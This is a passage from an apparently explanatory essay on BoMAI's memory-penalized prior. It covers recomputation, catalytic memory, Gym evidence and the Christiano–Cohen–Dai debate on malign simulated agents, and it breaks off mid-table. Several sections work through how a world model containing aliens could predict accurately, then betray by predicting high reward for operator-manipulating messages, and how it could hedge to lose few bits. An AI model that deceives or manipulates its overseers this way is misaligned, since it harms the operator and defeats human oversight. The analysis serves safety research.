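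Even under the repaired measure, fixed facts add very little space. A machine with a million states can have many millions of bits in its rule table, but log₂ of a million is only about 20. If a memory-register model adds a map of the outside world that doubles its number of states, its space increases by 1. The program factor penalizes the bigger table heavily, but the Space Requirements Assumption is only about space. *MemoWM* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for trained world models, between the storage for the model that all episodes share and the storage that each episode needs. In BoMAI, the outside facts that take up cells are mainly those that change between episodes.

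### Recomputing instead of storing

Because BoMAI's prior doesn't penalize time, a model can also save memory by recomputing results instead of storing them. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any t-step calculation on a multitape Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous result, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the bound from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million.

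Williams divides the calculation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of a few earlier blocks, which depend on still earlier ones, so the dependencies form a tree with the final block at the top and about t/b levels. Williams works through the tree with an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz that needs about b cells for the whole tree, plus a number of cells per level that grows only with the logarithm of b. Setting b to about √(t log t) balances these two amounts. Storing results at every level while computing the next would take about b cells per level, or about t cells overall, which saves nothing.

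The researchers who introduced this tree problem in 2012 conjectured that no algorithm could solve it in very little memory. According to Williams, Cook and Mertz's algorithms have made many people doubt the conjecture. Like the conjecture, the third premise relies on a seemingly obvious idea that has misled experts, which is that storing one thing while computing another takes enough memory for both.

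The theorem itself doesn't help a memory-register model much. Suppose the model describes the outside world in a million cells and updates each cell once for every second of the coming year. That takes about 30 trillion steps, which makes √(t log t) about 38 million, far more than the original million cells. Williams's method saves memory only when a calculation is short compared with the amount it stores.

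Recomputing also requires rereading the input. Complexity theorists normally let a program do this without counting the input as memory used. In BoMAI's machine, the description of the outside world is part of the input to the forecast, and it has to be on the bounded tape, where every cell counts as memory used. The model also has to store any actions and random bits that it will need again.

Like the memory-register model, the true model can recompute things instead of storing them. If both models shrink, the gap between them may shrink too, and a smaller gap requires a harsher β. But nothing in Williams's result suggests that the memory-register model would end up smaller than the true model.

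### Borrowing memory that is already full

A memory-register model might also make its forecast using the cells that hold its description of the room, then restore the description afterwards. Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman introduced catalytic computation in 2014, which reuses occupied memory in this way, although programmers usually keep unrelated calculations away from stored data (*Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing*, 2026). The name comes from chemical catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being used up. A catalytic program has a small empty tape and a large tape full of arbitrary data. It may change the full tape as it runs, but must restore it exactly by the end (*Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory*, 2026).

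A full tape can still be useful, as a method in *Streaming with Catalytic Memory* (Kaplan, Kaplan and Kaplan, 2026) shows. Suppose a program has to square the number of times a word occurs in a list. The word occurs 3 times, so the answer is 9. The program has an empty cell for the answer and a borrowed cell that already contains 7.

1. It squares the borrowed number and puts the result, 49, in the answer cell.
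2. It reads the list and adds 1 to the borrowed cell at each occurrence, which makes 10. It then subtracts 2 × 10² from the answer cell, which leaves −151.
3. It reads the list again in the same way, which makes 13 in the borrowed cell. It adds 13² to the answer cell, which makes 18.
4. It reads the list a third time and subtracts 2 at each occurrence, so the borrowed cell is back to 7. Half of 18 is 9.

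The method works for any starting number because that number cancels out of the answer. If the 7 were part of the description of the room, the memory-register model would have done a calculation in the memory holding the 7 without losing the 7.

Borrowed memory is less useful than empty memory, though. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) summarizes what a program can do with a large borrowed tape and an empty tape whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It can solve some problems that nobody knows how to solve with the small tape alone, but none outside ZPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve without error in reasonable average time. If the large tape were empty, the program could solve every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe includes much harder problems. A long simulation of the outside world might need empty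 memory.

Borrowing memory also relies on rereading the input. The program above read its list three times, twice to change the borrowed cell and once to restore it. Kaplan and colleagues show that borrowed memory doesn't help a program that can read its input only once. BoMAI's machine can read each past action and random bit only once unless it copies them. It can reread anything on the bounded tape, including a description of the outside world, but that description also takes up cells.

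A model can't use borrowed cells to store new facts about the outside world. To restore a cell, it needs a record of what it added, so it must also store the fact elsewhere. Borrowing can therefore reduce the space a memory-register model needs for calculation, but not the space it needs for facts the true model can do without.

### How small can a world model be?

Rosas and colleagues study how far a world model can be shrunk without any agent being able to tell the difference, whatever it does. They want to build simulations for testing AI systems that use fewer computing resources. To shrink a model, they merge memory states that lead to the same predictions for every possible future action. For models whose memory contains only information from the past, they prove that making every possible merge always produces the same smallest model, called the ε-transducer.

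Applied to predictions within one episode, this supports the intuition about the careful memory-register model. The true model can merge "guard present" and "guard absent" because they lead to the same predictions until the door opens. The careful model has to keep them separate because the reward it predicts for the trick depends on the guard. It also has to keep every distinction about the room that affects the operator's replies, since it predicts the same replies as the true model. Its smallest version therefore needs more memory states than the true model's, provided that everything the true model has to remember about the room affects those replies.

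The argument doesn't extend to the crude memory-register model, which doesn't distinguish the two states either. Rosas and colleagues require agreement about all possible actions, while the Space Requirements Assumption requires accuracy only for the actions that BoMAI and the mentor take. The smallest model can be much smaller if it doesn't have to be accurate for other actions.

There are also technical gaps. BoMAI's models can make random choices early and reveal them later, so their memory can contain information about the future that isn't in the past. Such a model can sometimes be smaller than the ε-transducer. Rosas and colleagues describe a test that can prove a model has the fewest possible memory states, but for some problems no ordinary model passes, and they know of no general algorithm for finding a passing model when one exists. Allowing negative "probabilities" can shrink models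 further, but BoMAI's machine can't use such models because it generates random outcomes, which can't have negative probabilities. Counting memory states also measures the information a model must keep from one action to the next, while BoMAI's prior penalizes the space it uses in between as well.

### The Gym evidence

Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence in existing AI systems that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk, for testing reinforcement learning agents. Gym had a public leaderboard where people posted their agents' results. For each task, Cohen and colleagues chose the agent with the smallest network from the neural network agents that scored above the median.

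They measured memory by the number of neurons in the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They excluded tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, leaving ten tasks.

| Task | Numbers describing the state, as published | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
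| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to have networks with wider layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, is about 0.90. However, two of the published sizes appear to be wrong, because an observation in Gym has 17 numbers in Walker2d and 111 in Ant. With these values, the correlation falls to about 0.85. Ant becomes by far the largest environment, but its network is only about a quarter as wide as BipedalWalker's.

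The width also varies a lot between environments of the same size. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same 24 numbers, but the harder one, which adds obstacles, has a layer four times as wide. Task difficulty might therefore explain some of the trend.

The bigger problem is that layer width is a poor measure of the kind of memory the assumption is about. An ordinary feedforward network keeps nothing from one timestep to the next, so its width measures how much it computes at once. Many of these agents also have no world model and only learn which actions work. Their programmers weren't trying to minimize network size, either. People often choose a width like 64 or 128 out of habit, so the smallest network on a leaderboard may be far larger than the task requires.

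Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They mainly wanted to show that experiments can provide evidence about the assumption. As a next step, they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, since the assumption concerns a room and the same room plus the outside world, but they hadn't found any data of that kind. Such a test would also need to let the model of the larger environment be wrong about actions that nobody takes, because a harmful model can be wrong about them too.

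## Could simulated agents survive the memory penalty?

A world model might contain intelligent agents who predict BoMAI's data well in order to gain influence over its users. The memory penalty may not eliminate such a model, because the agents could live and plan on the unbounded tape between episodes, where memory and time are not penalized. A severe penalty removes one advantage they might have, the ability to invent better ways to predict. But if their program is shorter than the true model and uses no more cells during the episode, no value of β will put the true model ahead of it.

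This kind of world model is a simulated-agent model. Its false predictions are the agents' deliberate choices, so it need not contain any mistake, unlike the memory-register model, which contains a fixed mistake about what reward is.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2016. It concerned a predictor that uses the universal prior, which penalizes only the length of a program. The argument has five premises:

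1. Very short programs can produce universes with intelligent life. Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four states could do it.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out the laws of their universe and notice that a short program could produce it. They conclude that their universe has a lot of weight in the universal prior.
3. Some of them want to influence decisions in other worlds. They don't all have to want this, because a strategy that a civilization adopts with a probability of 1/1000 costs only 10 bits.
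4. They can guess which part of their universe the program reads off as output, and control that part.
5. They can work out who uses the universal prior for important decisions, and predict the data those users will see.

Such a civilization would output accurate predictions until its program had a lot of posterior weight, and then change them to suit its own goals.

The program that simulates the agents only has to be shorter than other programs that predict equally well. The obvious alternative simulates our universe and reads off the data from a particular camera, whose location takes many bits to specify.

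*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later essay that restates the argument, uses an invented programming language to explain why the shortest program might take such a detour. The language is Python, except that it ignores any letter that doesn't appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to write the command that runs ordinary Python code, repeating each letter ten times, and then write the rest in ordinary Python. The program then has whatever security flaws ordinary Python has. In Christiano's argument, the detour goes through an alien civilization, and the program acquires the aliens' goals.

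The essay also estimates the length of the aliens' program, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in the most favorable language. The essay allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads off the output, and puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8-byte figure is a guess, and the author admits to not being an expert. By comparison, the essay estimates that singling out one important decision takes about a million bytes of information.

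The agents would influence BoMAI's actions through the rewards they predict. If their program became the MAP model, they could predict a high reward for a message that manipulates the operator, and BoMAI would send it.

### Algorithms A and B

Wei Dai made this argument in the 2019 thread, when the draft still penalized computing time. Dai wrote that if an exact simulation of physics were too slow to rank first, the leading model might instead contain an alien superintelligence that had found fast ways to predict the operator.

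Cohen replied by comparing two algorithms. Algorithm A predicts the operator. Algorithm B simulates aliens who decide to run algorithm A, runs A, and at some point computes when to betray the user and does so. B is slower because it does everything A does and more, so the time penalty favors A.

Dai answered that B might be shorter than A, because describing a superintelligence that has a reason to invent a good shortcut for predicting a human mind might take far fewer bits than writing out the shortcut itself. Under a mild time penalty, the prior would favor whichever of the two is shorter. Dai compared this to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to reach another star. A program for a general intelligence that solves each problem as it comes up could be much shorter than one that lists all the solutions.

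*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a similar objection, that a program which predicts well and then betrays must be longer than one which only predicts well. It replies that the program needs no separate code for the betrayal, because the agents' goals lead them both to predict well at first and to betray later. This is a good answer to the claim that betrayal always requires extra bits, but it doesn't show that B is shorter than A, which depends on how long A is.

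Christiano gave a reason to think A could be very long. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down, and a fast approximation of them takes N bits, where N is much larger. An ordinary program must contain all N bits of the approximation, but a program with agents in it needs only about n bits, because the agents discover the physics and derive the approximation themselves. If n were 1,000 and N were 1,000,000, the universal prior would give the program with agents 2^999,000 times as much weight.

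Cohen replied that a program doesn't need agents to do this. It could describe the physics and add an instruction, using only a fixed number of bits, to find the best approximation that takes a certain number of steps. Christiano objected that a brute-force search for the approximation would be so slow that the time penalty would give it almost no weight. A faster search would have to be clever, and Christiano asked for an example that no agent could beat on both speed and simplicity. Cohen had no specific algorithm to offer but expected one to exist, because many of the algorithms most useful to humanity have short descriptions.

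Cohen also argued that general systems are slow, because a machine that can run any algorithm needs several steps to imitate one step of a machine built for a single algorithm. Cohen was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated universe would cause an "egregious slowdown". Christiano suggested that the simulated physics might contain a bug that let the inhabitants run their own code directly on the underlying machine. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this, and Christiano agreed. BoMAI's world models don't allow it either, since nothing that happens on the tapes can change a model's rule table. Dai also suggested saving time by building the most important inner loops of the prediction algorithm into the program.

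Cohen responded to Dai's suggestion with a scale of programs. The scale starts with a short program in which life evolves and predicts very slowly. Programs further along have more of the prediction algorithm built in, which makes them faster but longer. The program at the far end has the whole algorithm built in, and the betrayal is an addition that only makes it longer. Christiano replied that building in just the innermost part of one loop would recover almost all the lost speed. Cohen answered that programs at both ends of the scale would lose to harmless ones, but had no argument that covered every point in between. Cohen asked for an example of such a loop.

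### One model or a weighted average

Cohen put the chance that simulated agents would dominate the draft's first prior at some point before the limit at about one in five, and considered that high enough to concede the point. The estimate wasn't higher partly because BoMAI plans with its MAP model alone. Cohen thought that if an agent planned with a weighted average of models, a team of civilizations with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight could take over our world. An agent that plans with a MAP model uses only the model with the most weight, so civilizations in different programs can't combine their weight.

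Suppose 45 simulated-agent models have 1% of the weight each, the true model has 5%, and other honest models share the rest in smaller portions. Every model predicts a reward of 0.6 for a sound proposal. For a manipulative message, the 45 models predict 1.0 and the others predict 0.3. The weighted average for that message is 0.615, so an agent that used the average would send it. BoMAI would use the true model and write the sound proposal.

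Christiano doubted that planning with only the MAP model would help much. The top-ranked program is whichever happens to be slightly shorter than the others, so choosing the MAP model is much like drawing a model at random from the prior. If simulated agents have most of the weight, the MAP model is probably one of theirs. Planning with one model therefore protects BoMAI only if harmful models have a minority of the weight.

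In Christiano's argument, a civilization can hedge by sending the same data through many parts of its universe at once, and every program that reads any of those parts adds to its influence. Only the heaviest of these programs matters to BoMAI, so hedging helps the civilization less. But many programs are also equivalent to the true model, and their weights can't be combined either, so it isn't obvious which side loses more.

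### Free work between episodes

The published prior doesn't penalize time, so being slower than A no longer counts against B. It doesn't penalize memory between episodes either, and the unbounded tape has room for a whole universe and its history.

The draft's first prior had a similar gap. A program first wrote out a description of a world model, and the penalty applied only to the time the world model took to run. Christiano noticed that the program could compute the right predictions for every possible course of the first N episodes and store them in a lookup table. He gave the example of a physics simulation that took 10^15 steps, with β below 0.999. Running this simulation inside the world model would divide the model's weight by at least e^(10^12), but using the table would avoid nearly all of this penalty. The penalty would then have no effect until N exceeded a certain "busy beaver"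 number, which is far more episodes than could ever be run in practice. Cohen suggested a different formula, and the updated draft replaced the prior.

In the published version, the bounded tape prevents this trick. A lookup table would have to be on that tape when the episode started. With only ten possible messages and three timesteps, it would need 1,110 entries, one for each sequence of one, two or three messages. BoMAI's messages are whole texts, so a complete table would be far larger than any description of the room. The model therefore needs a compact way to compute predictions during the episode.

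A simulated-agent model could work like this:

1. Before the first episode, the machine simulates an alien universe on the unbounded tape until a civilization has evolved, learned about our physics and identified BoMAI's room.
2. The civilization works out what state the operator will be in when the door locks.
3. The machine copies what it needs for the next episode to the bounded tape.
4. During the episode, the alien universe stands still while the machine predicts the operator's replies using only the bounded tape.
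5. After the episode, the civilization carries on from step 2.

The model pays for memory only in step 4, so the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the alien universe.

### Inventing a predictor costs cells

Christiano's argument about n and N bits works differently under this prior. Because the prior penalizes memory but not time, the aliens would look for an approximation that saves memory rather than a fast one. The instructions for that approximation could also be long.

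Suppose the aliens invent a predictor whose instructions take 1,000 bits. The machine's rule table can't change, so the instructions have to occupy about 1,000 cells of the bounded tape during the episode. Another program could have the same instructions in its rule table from the start, which would make it about 1,000 bits longer but use no extra tape. The table compares the extra tape with the extra program length, assuming that each bit of length halves a model's weight.

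| β | Cost of one cell | Instructions on the bounded tape | Instructions in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | About 150 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 2^−107 | 107 bits | 107,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

When β is below 0.5, deriving the instructions is penalized more than having them built in. The severe penalties that the theorem requires therefore disadvantage agents whose strength is inventing a predictor. The 2021 version of the prior also counts internal states as memory, but only logarithmically, so building the instructions in still carries a smaller penalty when β is severe.

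At a mild β, agents could save bits by deriving the instructions, but so could a harmless program. The published prior does not penalize brute-force search between episodes, whereas the draft's prior made it too slow. An episode has only finitely many possible histories, so a program that described our physics could test small predictors one by one until it found one that gave the right probabilities for every history. Cohen's reply to the argument about n and N bits is therefore stronger for the published prior than for the draft's.

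### The same cells with different contents

A severe penalty pushes the leading models towards the far end of Cohen's scale, where the whole predictor is built in. Cohen argued that adding agents is useless there. But the built-in predictor covers only the room during an episode. Between episodes, the program must still compute what happens to the operator outside and write an up-to-date description of the operator on the bounded tape. Neither the papers nor the thread discusses whether agents could do this part of the work.

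| Stage | True model | Simulated-agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Between episodes | Simulates our world | Simulates aliens, who simulate our world |
| Start of the episode | Writes an accurate description of the operator | Writes the description the aliens have chosen |
| During the episode | Runs the built-in predictor | Runs the same built-in predictor |

Both models use the same number of cells, so changing β doesn't affect their relative weight. The proof of Lemma 1 doesn't help either, because it covers only models larger than the true one. Whether the aliens' model ranks higher depends on whether specifying their universe takes fewer bits than specifying ours and finding the right room in it. The aliens would also have to know what format the built-in predictor uses for its description of the operator. They can't look at the program's rule table, so they must either guess the format or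 get it from the program in some other way, which would make the program longer.

### What a betrayal costs

Betrayal in this design needs no extra cells. The aliens decide when to betray while on the unbounded tape. They then describe an operator who would give a high reward for the message they want BoMAI to send, and the predictor does its usual calculation using this false description.

The betrayal does make the aliens' model less accurate. If the model gives a reward of 0.3 no chance at all and the operator then gives 0.3, its weight falls to zero permanently. But the aliens can hedge by giving that reward some probability. Suppose an honest proposal would earn 0.8. The aliens could predict that the manipulative message has a 72% chance of earning 1.0 and a 28% chance of earning 0.3, for an average of 0.804, just enough for BoMAI to prefer the message. When the operator gives 0.3, the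 true model had assigned that outcome a probability of 1 and the aliens' model 0.28, so the aliens' model loses less than 2 bits relative to the true model. If it started with a 30-bit lead, it would still be ahead after 16 such betrayals.

The aliens may also be able to use each betrayal for more than one message, because BoMAI chooses its MAP model only at the start of an episode.

Each false prediction about something BoMAI actually does still lowers the weight of the aliens' world model, so they can cause trouble only finitely many times, though one success may be enough.

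Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, later designed an imitation learner that responds differently when its models disagree. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model whose posterior weight is above a certain threshold, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human what to do. If one model suddenly favors an action that the true model gives almost no probability, the learner almost never takes that action on its own. This works only while the true model is above the threshold. If a harmful model had a 30-bit lead, the threshold would have to be less than about a billionth of that model's weight to include the true model. Many other models might then be above the threshold too, so the learner would ask for help more often.

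### Would the theorem cover such a model?

The Space Requirements Assumption covers only models that are accurate on-policy about the entire future. If the aliens are likely to eventually make a false prediction about an action that BoMAI then takes, their model is already inaccurate by this standard, even if it has been right so far. So the assumption doesn't apply to it, and BoMAI can get rid of it only by trial and error.

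Simulated agents could last much longer if they never made a false prediction about the actions BoMAI actually takes. They could behave like Rohin Shah's action-filtering model, which steers BoMAI by falsely predicting zero reward for actions that nobody then tries. The agents would have less freedom than if they lied openly, because the message they chose would have to earn at least as much reward as anything the mentor might do. A question as open as a request for a research proposal could still leave them many options.

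Like Shah's model, this one is benign if any function of the state of the world counts as a feature, and non-benign if only natural features count. In the second case, the assumption requires it to use more cells than the true model, but nothing guarantees that it does. It can leave out how the operator would respond to the messages it rejects, and use the cells this saves for the rule that rejects them.

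The causal part of the definition also fails to capture the problem with this model. The criterion is whether a reward depends on events outside the room that BoMAI's actions cause. The aliens' decision is an event in a computation, and might depend only on what they want and what they knew before the episode started. A model could therefore be dangerous even if, while predicting, it represents no outside consequences of the current episode's actions.

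### Could the aliens know what their program outputs?

If the two models use equal memory, the outcome depends on whether the aliens' program is shorter than the true model. Cohen and Christiano argued about a similar question in 2021, when Cohen published a response to the 2016 argument. They discussed the ordinary universal prior, but most of their points also apply to BoMAI's work between episodes.

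Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants of a program can't find out how it produces its output. The output tape is write-only, so nothing written there affects their universe. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. Cohen gave the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would have no reason to prefer any of the 3^80 combinations. Cohen added that betrayal would be suicidal for inhabitants who exist only because somebody is running their program to make predictions, since a wrong prediction could end their world.

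Christiano replied that the aliens don't need to know which program they are in. They are in all the programs that produce their universe, and they only need some of these to output the right data. If they guess wrong about how a program encodes its output, the program produces nonsense and loses its weight immediately, rather than making a long run of correct predictions followed by the wrong lie.

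He also pointed out that a camera on Earth is a very unnatural thing for a program to read from. For illustration, he supposed that one in 2^1000 output rules reads from a given camera, while one in 2^600 reads from the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced alien civilization could control. The aliens' chance of success would be tiny, but still 2^400 times the camera's.

Cohen later accepted that the inhabitants do know something about the output, because the output is probably simple to describe in terms of their world. If they write a string somewhere, their program becomes slightly more likely to output it. Cohen still thought this gave them very little control, and offered rough estimates of what each step would require.

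| Step | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well which outputs they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to predict data that matter to decision-makers | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96 bits** | |
| A program that predicts such data directly, without agents | 30 bits | 18–100 |

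The ranges are Cohen's 50% intervals for what the estimates would become after another hour of thought. On these figures, the harmless program leads by 66 bits, which gives it about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. Christiano replied that the first three steps should be replaced by a single estimate for the simplest program that searches possible worlds for a pattern agents could produce deliberately. If that program took 30 bits, the same as Cohen's direct program, the lead would shrink to 20 bits, or a factor of about a million. The ranges are much wider than 20 bits, so the estimates don't settle which program would have more weight.

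BoMAI's machine may make things easier for the aliens than the machine Cohen was describing. Its world models also read an action tape, which contains BoMAI's messages. Suppose the aliens send out a request for a cancer research agenda in one part of their universe and a question about bridges in another. If the next message on the action tape proposes a cancer research agenda, they learn which part the program reads from. This works only if the program lets the action tape affect something they can observe, but any accurate model has to respond to BoMAI's messages somehow. The machine also starts between episodes, when it can't output anything, so a civilization could have time to develop before the output begins. The program would still need a rule for when to start the first episode, such as waiting for a signal that only a civilization would be likely to send.

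A more recent objection is that the argument is circular. To know what users of the universal prior will do, the aliens have to know what that prior predicts, and no program can compute it exactly. They would have to use an approximation, which might itself contain simulated aliens using a still rougher approximation, and so on. Each level depends on the one inside it, and it isn't clear that the series converges. This is a bigger problem for planning a betrayal than for predicting the operator, because the aliens can read BoMAI's messages from the action tape without having to predict them, but to plan a betrayal they would need to know when their own program was the MAP model.

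Christiano's main remaining doubt was whether any sophisticated civilization would want to do this. BoMAI gives a civilization less reason to try than most users of such a prior would, because nobody can run BoMAI as written and its prior is so unusual that a civilization would have to single it out. But *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that the argument needs only one universe whose inhabitants are interested. For BoMAI, the program containing that universe would also have to outrank every harmless program of equal accuracy. A harsher memory penalty can't prevent this if the program needs no extra memory cells during the episode.

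## Would charging for time or circuit size work better?

BoMAI's prior penalizes neither memory nor time between episodes, so a model that simulates an agent can plan then without penalty. A time penalty would count that planning, and the first versions of BoMAI had one. It heavily penalizes models that simulate elaborate alien civilizations, but it also penalizes the true model for simulating the outside world. A penalty on circuit size works better against simulated agents but makes learning much slower. Neither penalty reliably corrects false predictions about actions that nobody takes.

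### Speed priors

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed an alternative to the universal prior that gives little weight to data that take a long time to compute. The prior is based on a procedure that runs every program in phases. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 4-bit program gets 64, and each later phase doubles these allowances. Serious Science, a popular science site, describes the speed prior as a way to turn limited resources into prior probabilities.

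Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a simpler variant. If a program prints a string in t steps, its contribution to the string's prior probability is

2^(−program length) ÷ t

Doubling the running time therefore lowers the contribution as much as adding one bit to the program. In Schmidhuber's version, an extra bit matters twice as much, so it has the same effect as quadrupling the time.

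The universal prior cannot be computed. Filan and colleagues' variant can, though extremely slowly, and it predicts well when the world is not too hard to simulate. They assume that a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The total extra loss over n predictions, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, is then at most on the order of √(n log n). If the data involve no randomness, the number of mistakes grows only like log n. Filan and colleagues proved such a bound for Schmidhuber's original prior only when the data involve no randomness.

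BoMAI can't use either prior, because both give every infinite sequence a probability of zero. Printing a trillion symbols takes at least a trillion steps, so in Filan and colleagues' variant no string of that length can have a probability above one in a trillion, and the limit keeps falling as strings get longer. In the 2019 thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that an agent can still do well under such a prior if it averages over all its models. An agent that plans with its MAP model also does well if the true model has a positive prior weight. But Cohen's proofs seemed to fail for an agent that used a MAP model and gave the true model no weight.

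### A time budget for each episode

In their draft, Cohen and colleagues therefore gave each world model a fixed budget of ℓ steps per episode and multiplied its prior weight by β for each step in the budget. The penalty doesn't grow as episodes accumulate, so the true model keeps a positive weight.

This penalty is far larger than a speed prior's. Suppose a model takes 10^15 steps per episode and runs for 1,000 episodes. Filan and colleagues' prior penalizes its 10^18 total steps by about 60 bits, while the draft's penalty at β = 0.999 is about 1.4 trillion bits.

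A time penalty doesn't by itself separate the true model from the memory-register model, since both have to simulate the outside world at some point. The amnesia drug described earlier created the difference. The operator was given the drug at random, in an antechamber on the way out. The true model could read whether the operator had received it before simulating what happened next, while the memory-register model had to guess and start again if the guess was wrong.

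The Useless Computation Assumption was that a model couldn't reuse all the work from a wrong guess. For a cautious estimate, Cohen and colleagues supposed that it could reuse 90%. With an even chance of amnesia, they put the expected waste at

0.1 × 1/4 × (steps needed between episodes)

or 2.5% of the between-episode computation.

That percentage determines how much a safe penalty would hinder BoMAI. Suppose the memory-register model's program is 30 bits shorter than the true model's. The penalty on its extra steps must then exceed 30 bits. The true model takes at least 40 times that many steps, so its own penalty must exceed 1,200 bits. In the earlier memory example, where the true model needed 1,000 cells and its rival 1,200, the true model's penalty had to exceed only 150 bits. With a gap of one cell, it would have to exceed 30,000 bits. Penalizing memory is therefore better than penalizing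 time only if the rival's extra memory is a larger fraction of the true model's memory than its extra steps are of the true model's steps.

Another drawback of the antechamber was that an even chance of amnesia would waste about half the episodes, since an operator who forgot an episode couldn't tell anyone what BoMAI had said.

### Free computation before the penalty starts

The draft's first prior didn't penalize the time a program spent writing out a world model, and Christiano's lookup table relied on this. In his example, simulating the physics for 10^15 steps at β = 0.999 would divide a model's weight by about e^(0.001 × 10^15), or e^(10^12), but a model with a table avoids nearly all of that penalty. The program that writes the table needs the laws of physics, a fixed set of instructions for filling in the table, and the number of episodes N to cover.

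Only the program's length counts, so the size of the table doesn't matter. Even an enormous N can have a short description, such as "ten to the power of ten to the power of ten". The physics simulation can rank above the table only when describing a large enough N takes about a trillion bits. The largest number that a halting program of a given length can print is called a busy beaver number, and for a trillion bits it is unimaginably large. Until BoMAI has run for that many episodes, program length decides which model leads, and the time penalty has almost no effect. Christiano thought that simulated agents would probably take over under those conditions.

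The proof still held, because "eventually" can mean after any finite number of episodes. Cohen recalled thinking about models that compute predictions in advance, but not realizing how serious a problem they were before the limit is reached.

Cohen first proposed penalizing the writing stage too, at a lower rate. If writing the description took T steps, the model's weight would be multiplied by β^(cT). Cohen suggested β = 0.9 and c = 1/20, so that 20 steps of preparation would be penalized as much as one step in the budget for each episode. A table covering every possible sequence of actions would then be penalized too heavily to compete. In the worst case, a program that somehow predicted BoMAI's actions and prepared only for those could still be favored for up to about 20 episodes. Christiano pointed out that such a program would also have to predict every random detail of the observations.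 Cohen welcomed this but didn't want the agent's safety to depend on the world being random.

The May 2019 version removed the writing stage and based a model's weight on the number of internal states in its machine, much as the 2021 prior does. A table built into the machine needs at least one state for each entry. With ten possible messages and three timesteps per episode, a table for 20 episodes would need about 10^60 states, and each extra state lowers the weight.

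Cohen had earlier argued against ranking machines by their number of states. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, needs only a few states. If it reads random bits and runs them as a program, its predictions are an average over all programs. If such a machine became the MAP model, BoMAI would again plan with a weighted average. The time penalty offers some protection, because a universal machine takes several steps to imitate one step of a specialized machine. With the numbers above, doubling the running time adds another 1.4 trillion bits to the penalty.

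Some computation still went unpenalized, because every model could exceed its budget by a total of n steps over its lifetime. This allowance was included because starting a simulation of the world takes more work than continuing it. Suppose n is 10^18. A model that takes 10^15 steps per episode could then declare a budget of a single step and run for about 1,000 episodes with almost no time penalty before it had to halt. Cohen and colleagues recognized that a large n delays the penalty on slow models, but a small n might exclude the true model.

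### What changed with the switch to memory

The published version replaces the time penalty with a penalty on memory used during the episode, so it no longer needs the antechamber, the Useless Computation Assumption, or the No Grue Assumption about exceptions for particular actions. In February 2020, Cohen called the new prior "totally different, and much better".

The switch also removed a limit on what the true model could be. A fixed time budget caps the number of steps per episode. Suppose the operator consults an archive between episodes, and the archive gets longer every day. A Turing machine has to move its head further and further to find the right page, so it eventually exceeds any fixed budget. In the published version, the machine can make these moves between episodes without a penalty.

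The same exemption applies to simulated agents. In the simulated-agent model described earlier, a machine simulates aliens between episodes, and the aliens simulate our world. The draft's prior would have penalized both simulations every time, but the published prior penalizes neither if the results fit in the same number of cells.

It's less clear how many harmful models the time penalty would have excluded. Christiano agreed that it would probably rule out "crazy alien civilizations", but not "simpler scientists", which would take much less computation to simulate. Wei Dai expected that a fairly harsh penalty would favor a program that contains an artificial intelligence directly, without simulating evolution or an alien planet. Such a program might still have harmful goals, and it could spend nearly all its time on prediction and only a tiny part considering when to betray its users.

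A prior could penalize time between episodes as well as memory during them. This would count the aliens' extra work, but it would also bring back the penalty for simulating the outside world and the need for a fixed time budget.

### Charging for circuit size

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which computes a new bit from one or two others. Unlike a program, a circuit has no loops, so each gate operates only once per input. Repeating a calculation a million times takes a million copies of the gates that perform it. Counting gates therefore penalizes a long calculation even if a short program could describe it.

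Christiano suggested in the thread that a steep enough penalty of this kind might defeat simulated agents. Agents have an advantage under the universal prior because they can derive a complicated predictor from simple physics. But the derivation gives the same answer every time, so a circuit can contain the finished predictor without the derivation.

The table compares the two penalties, using invented numbers. The physics takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a fast approximation of it takes 1,000,000.

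| | Agents derive the approximation | The approximation is built in |
|---|---|---|
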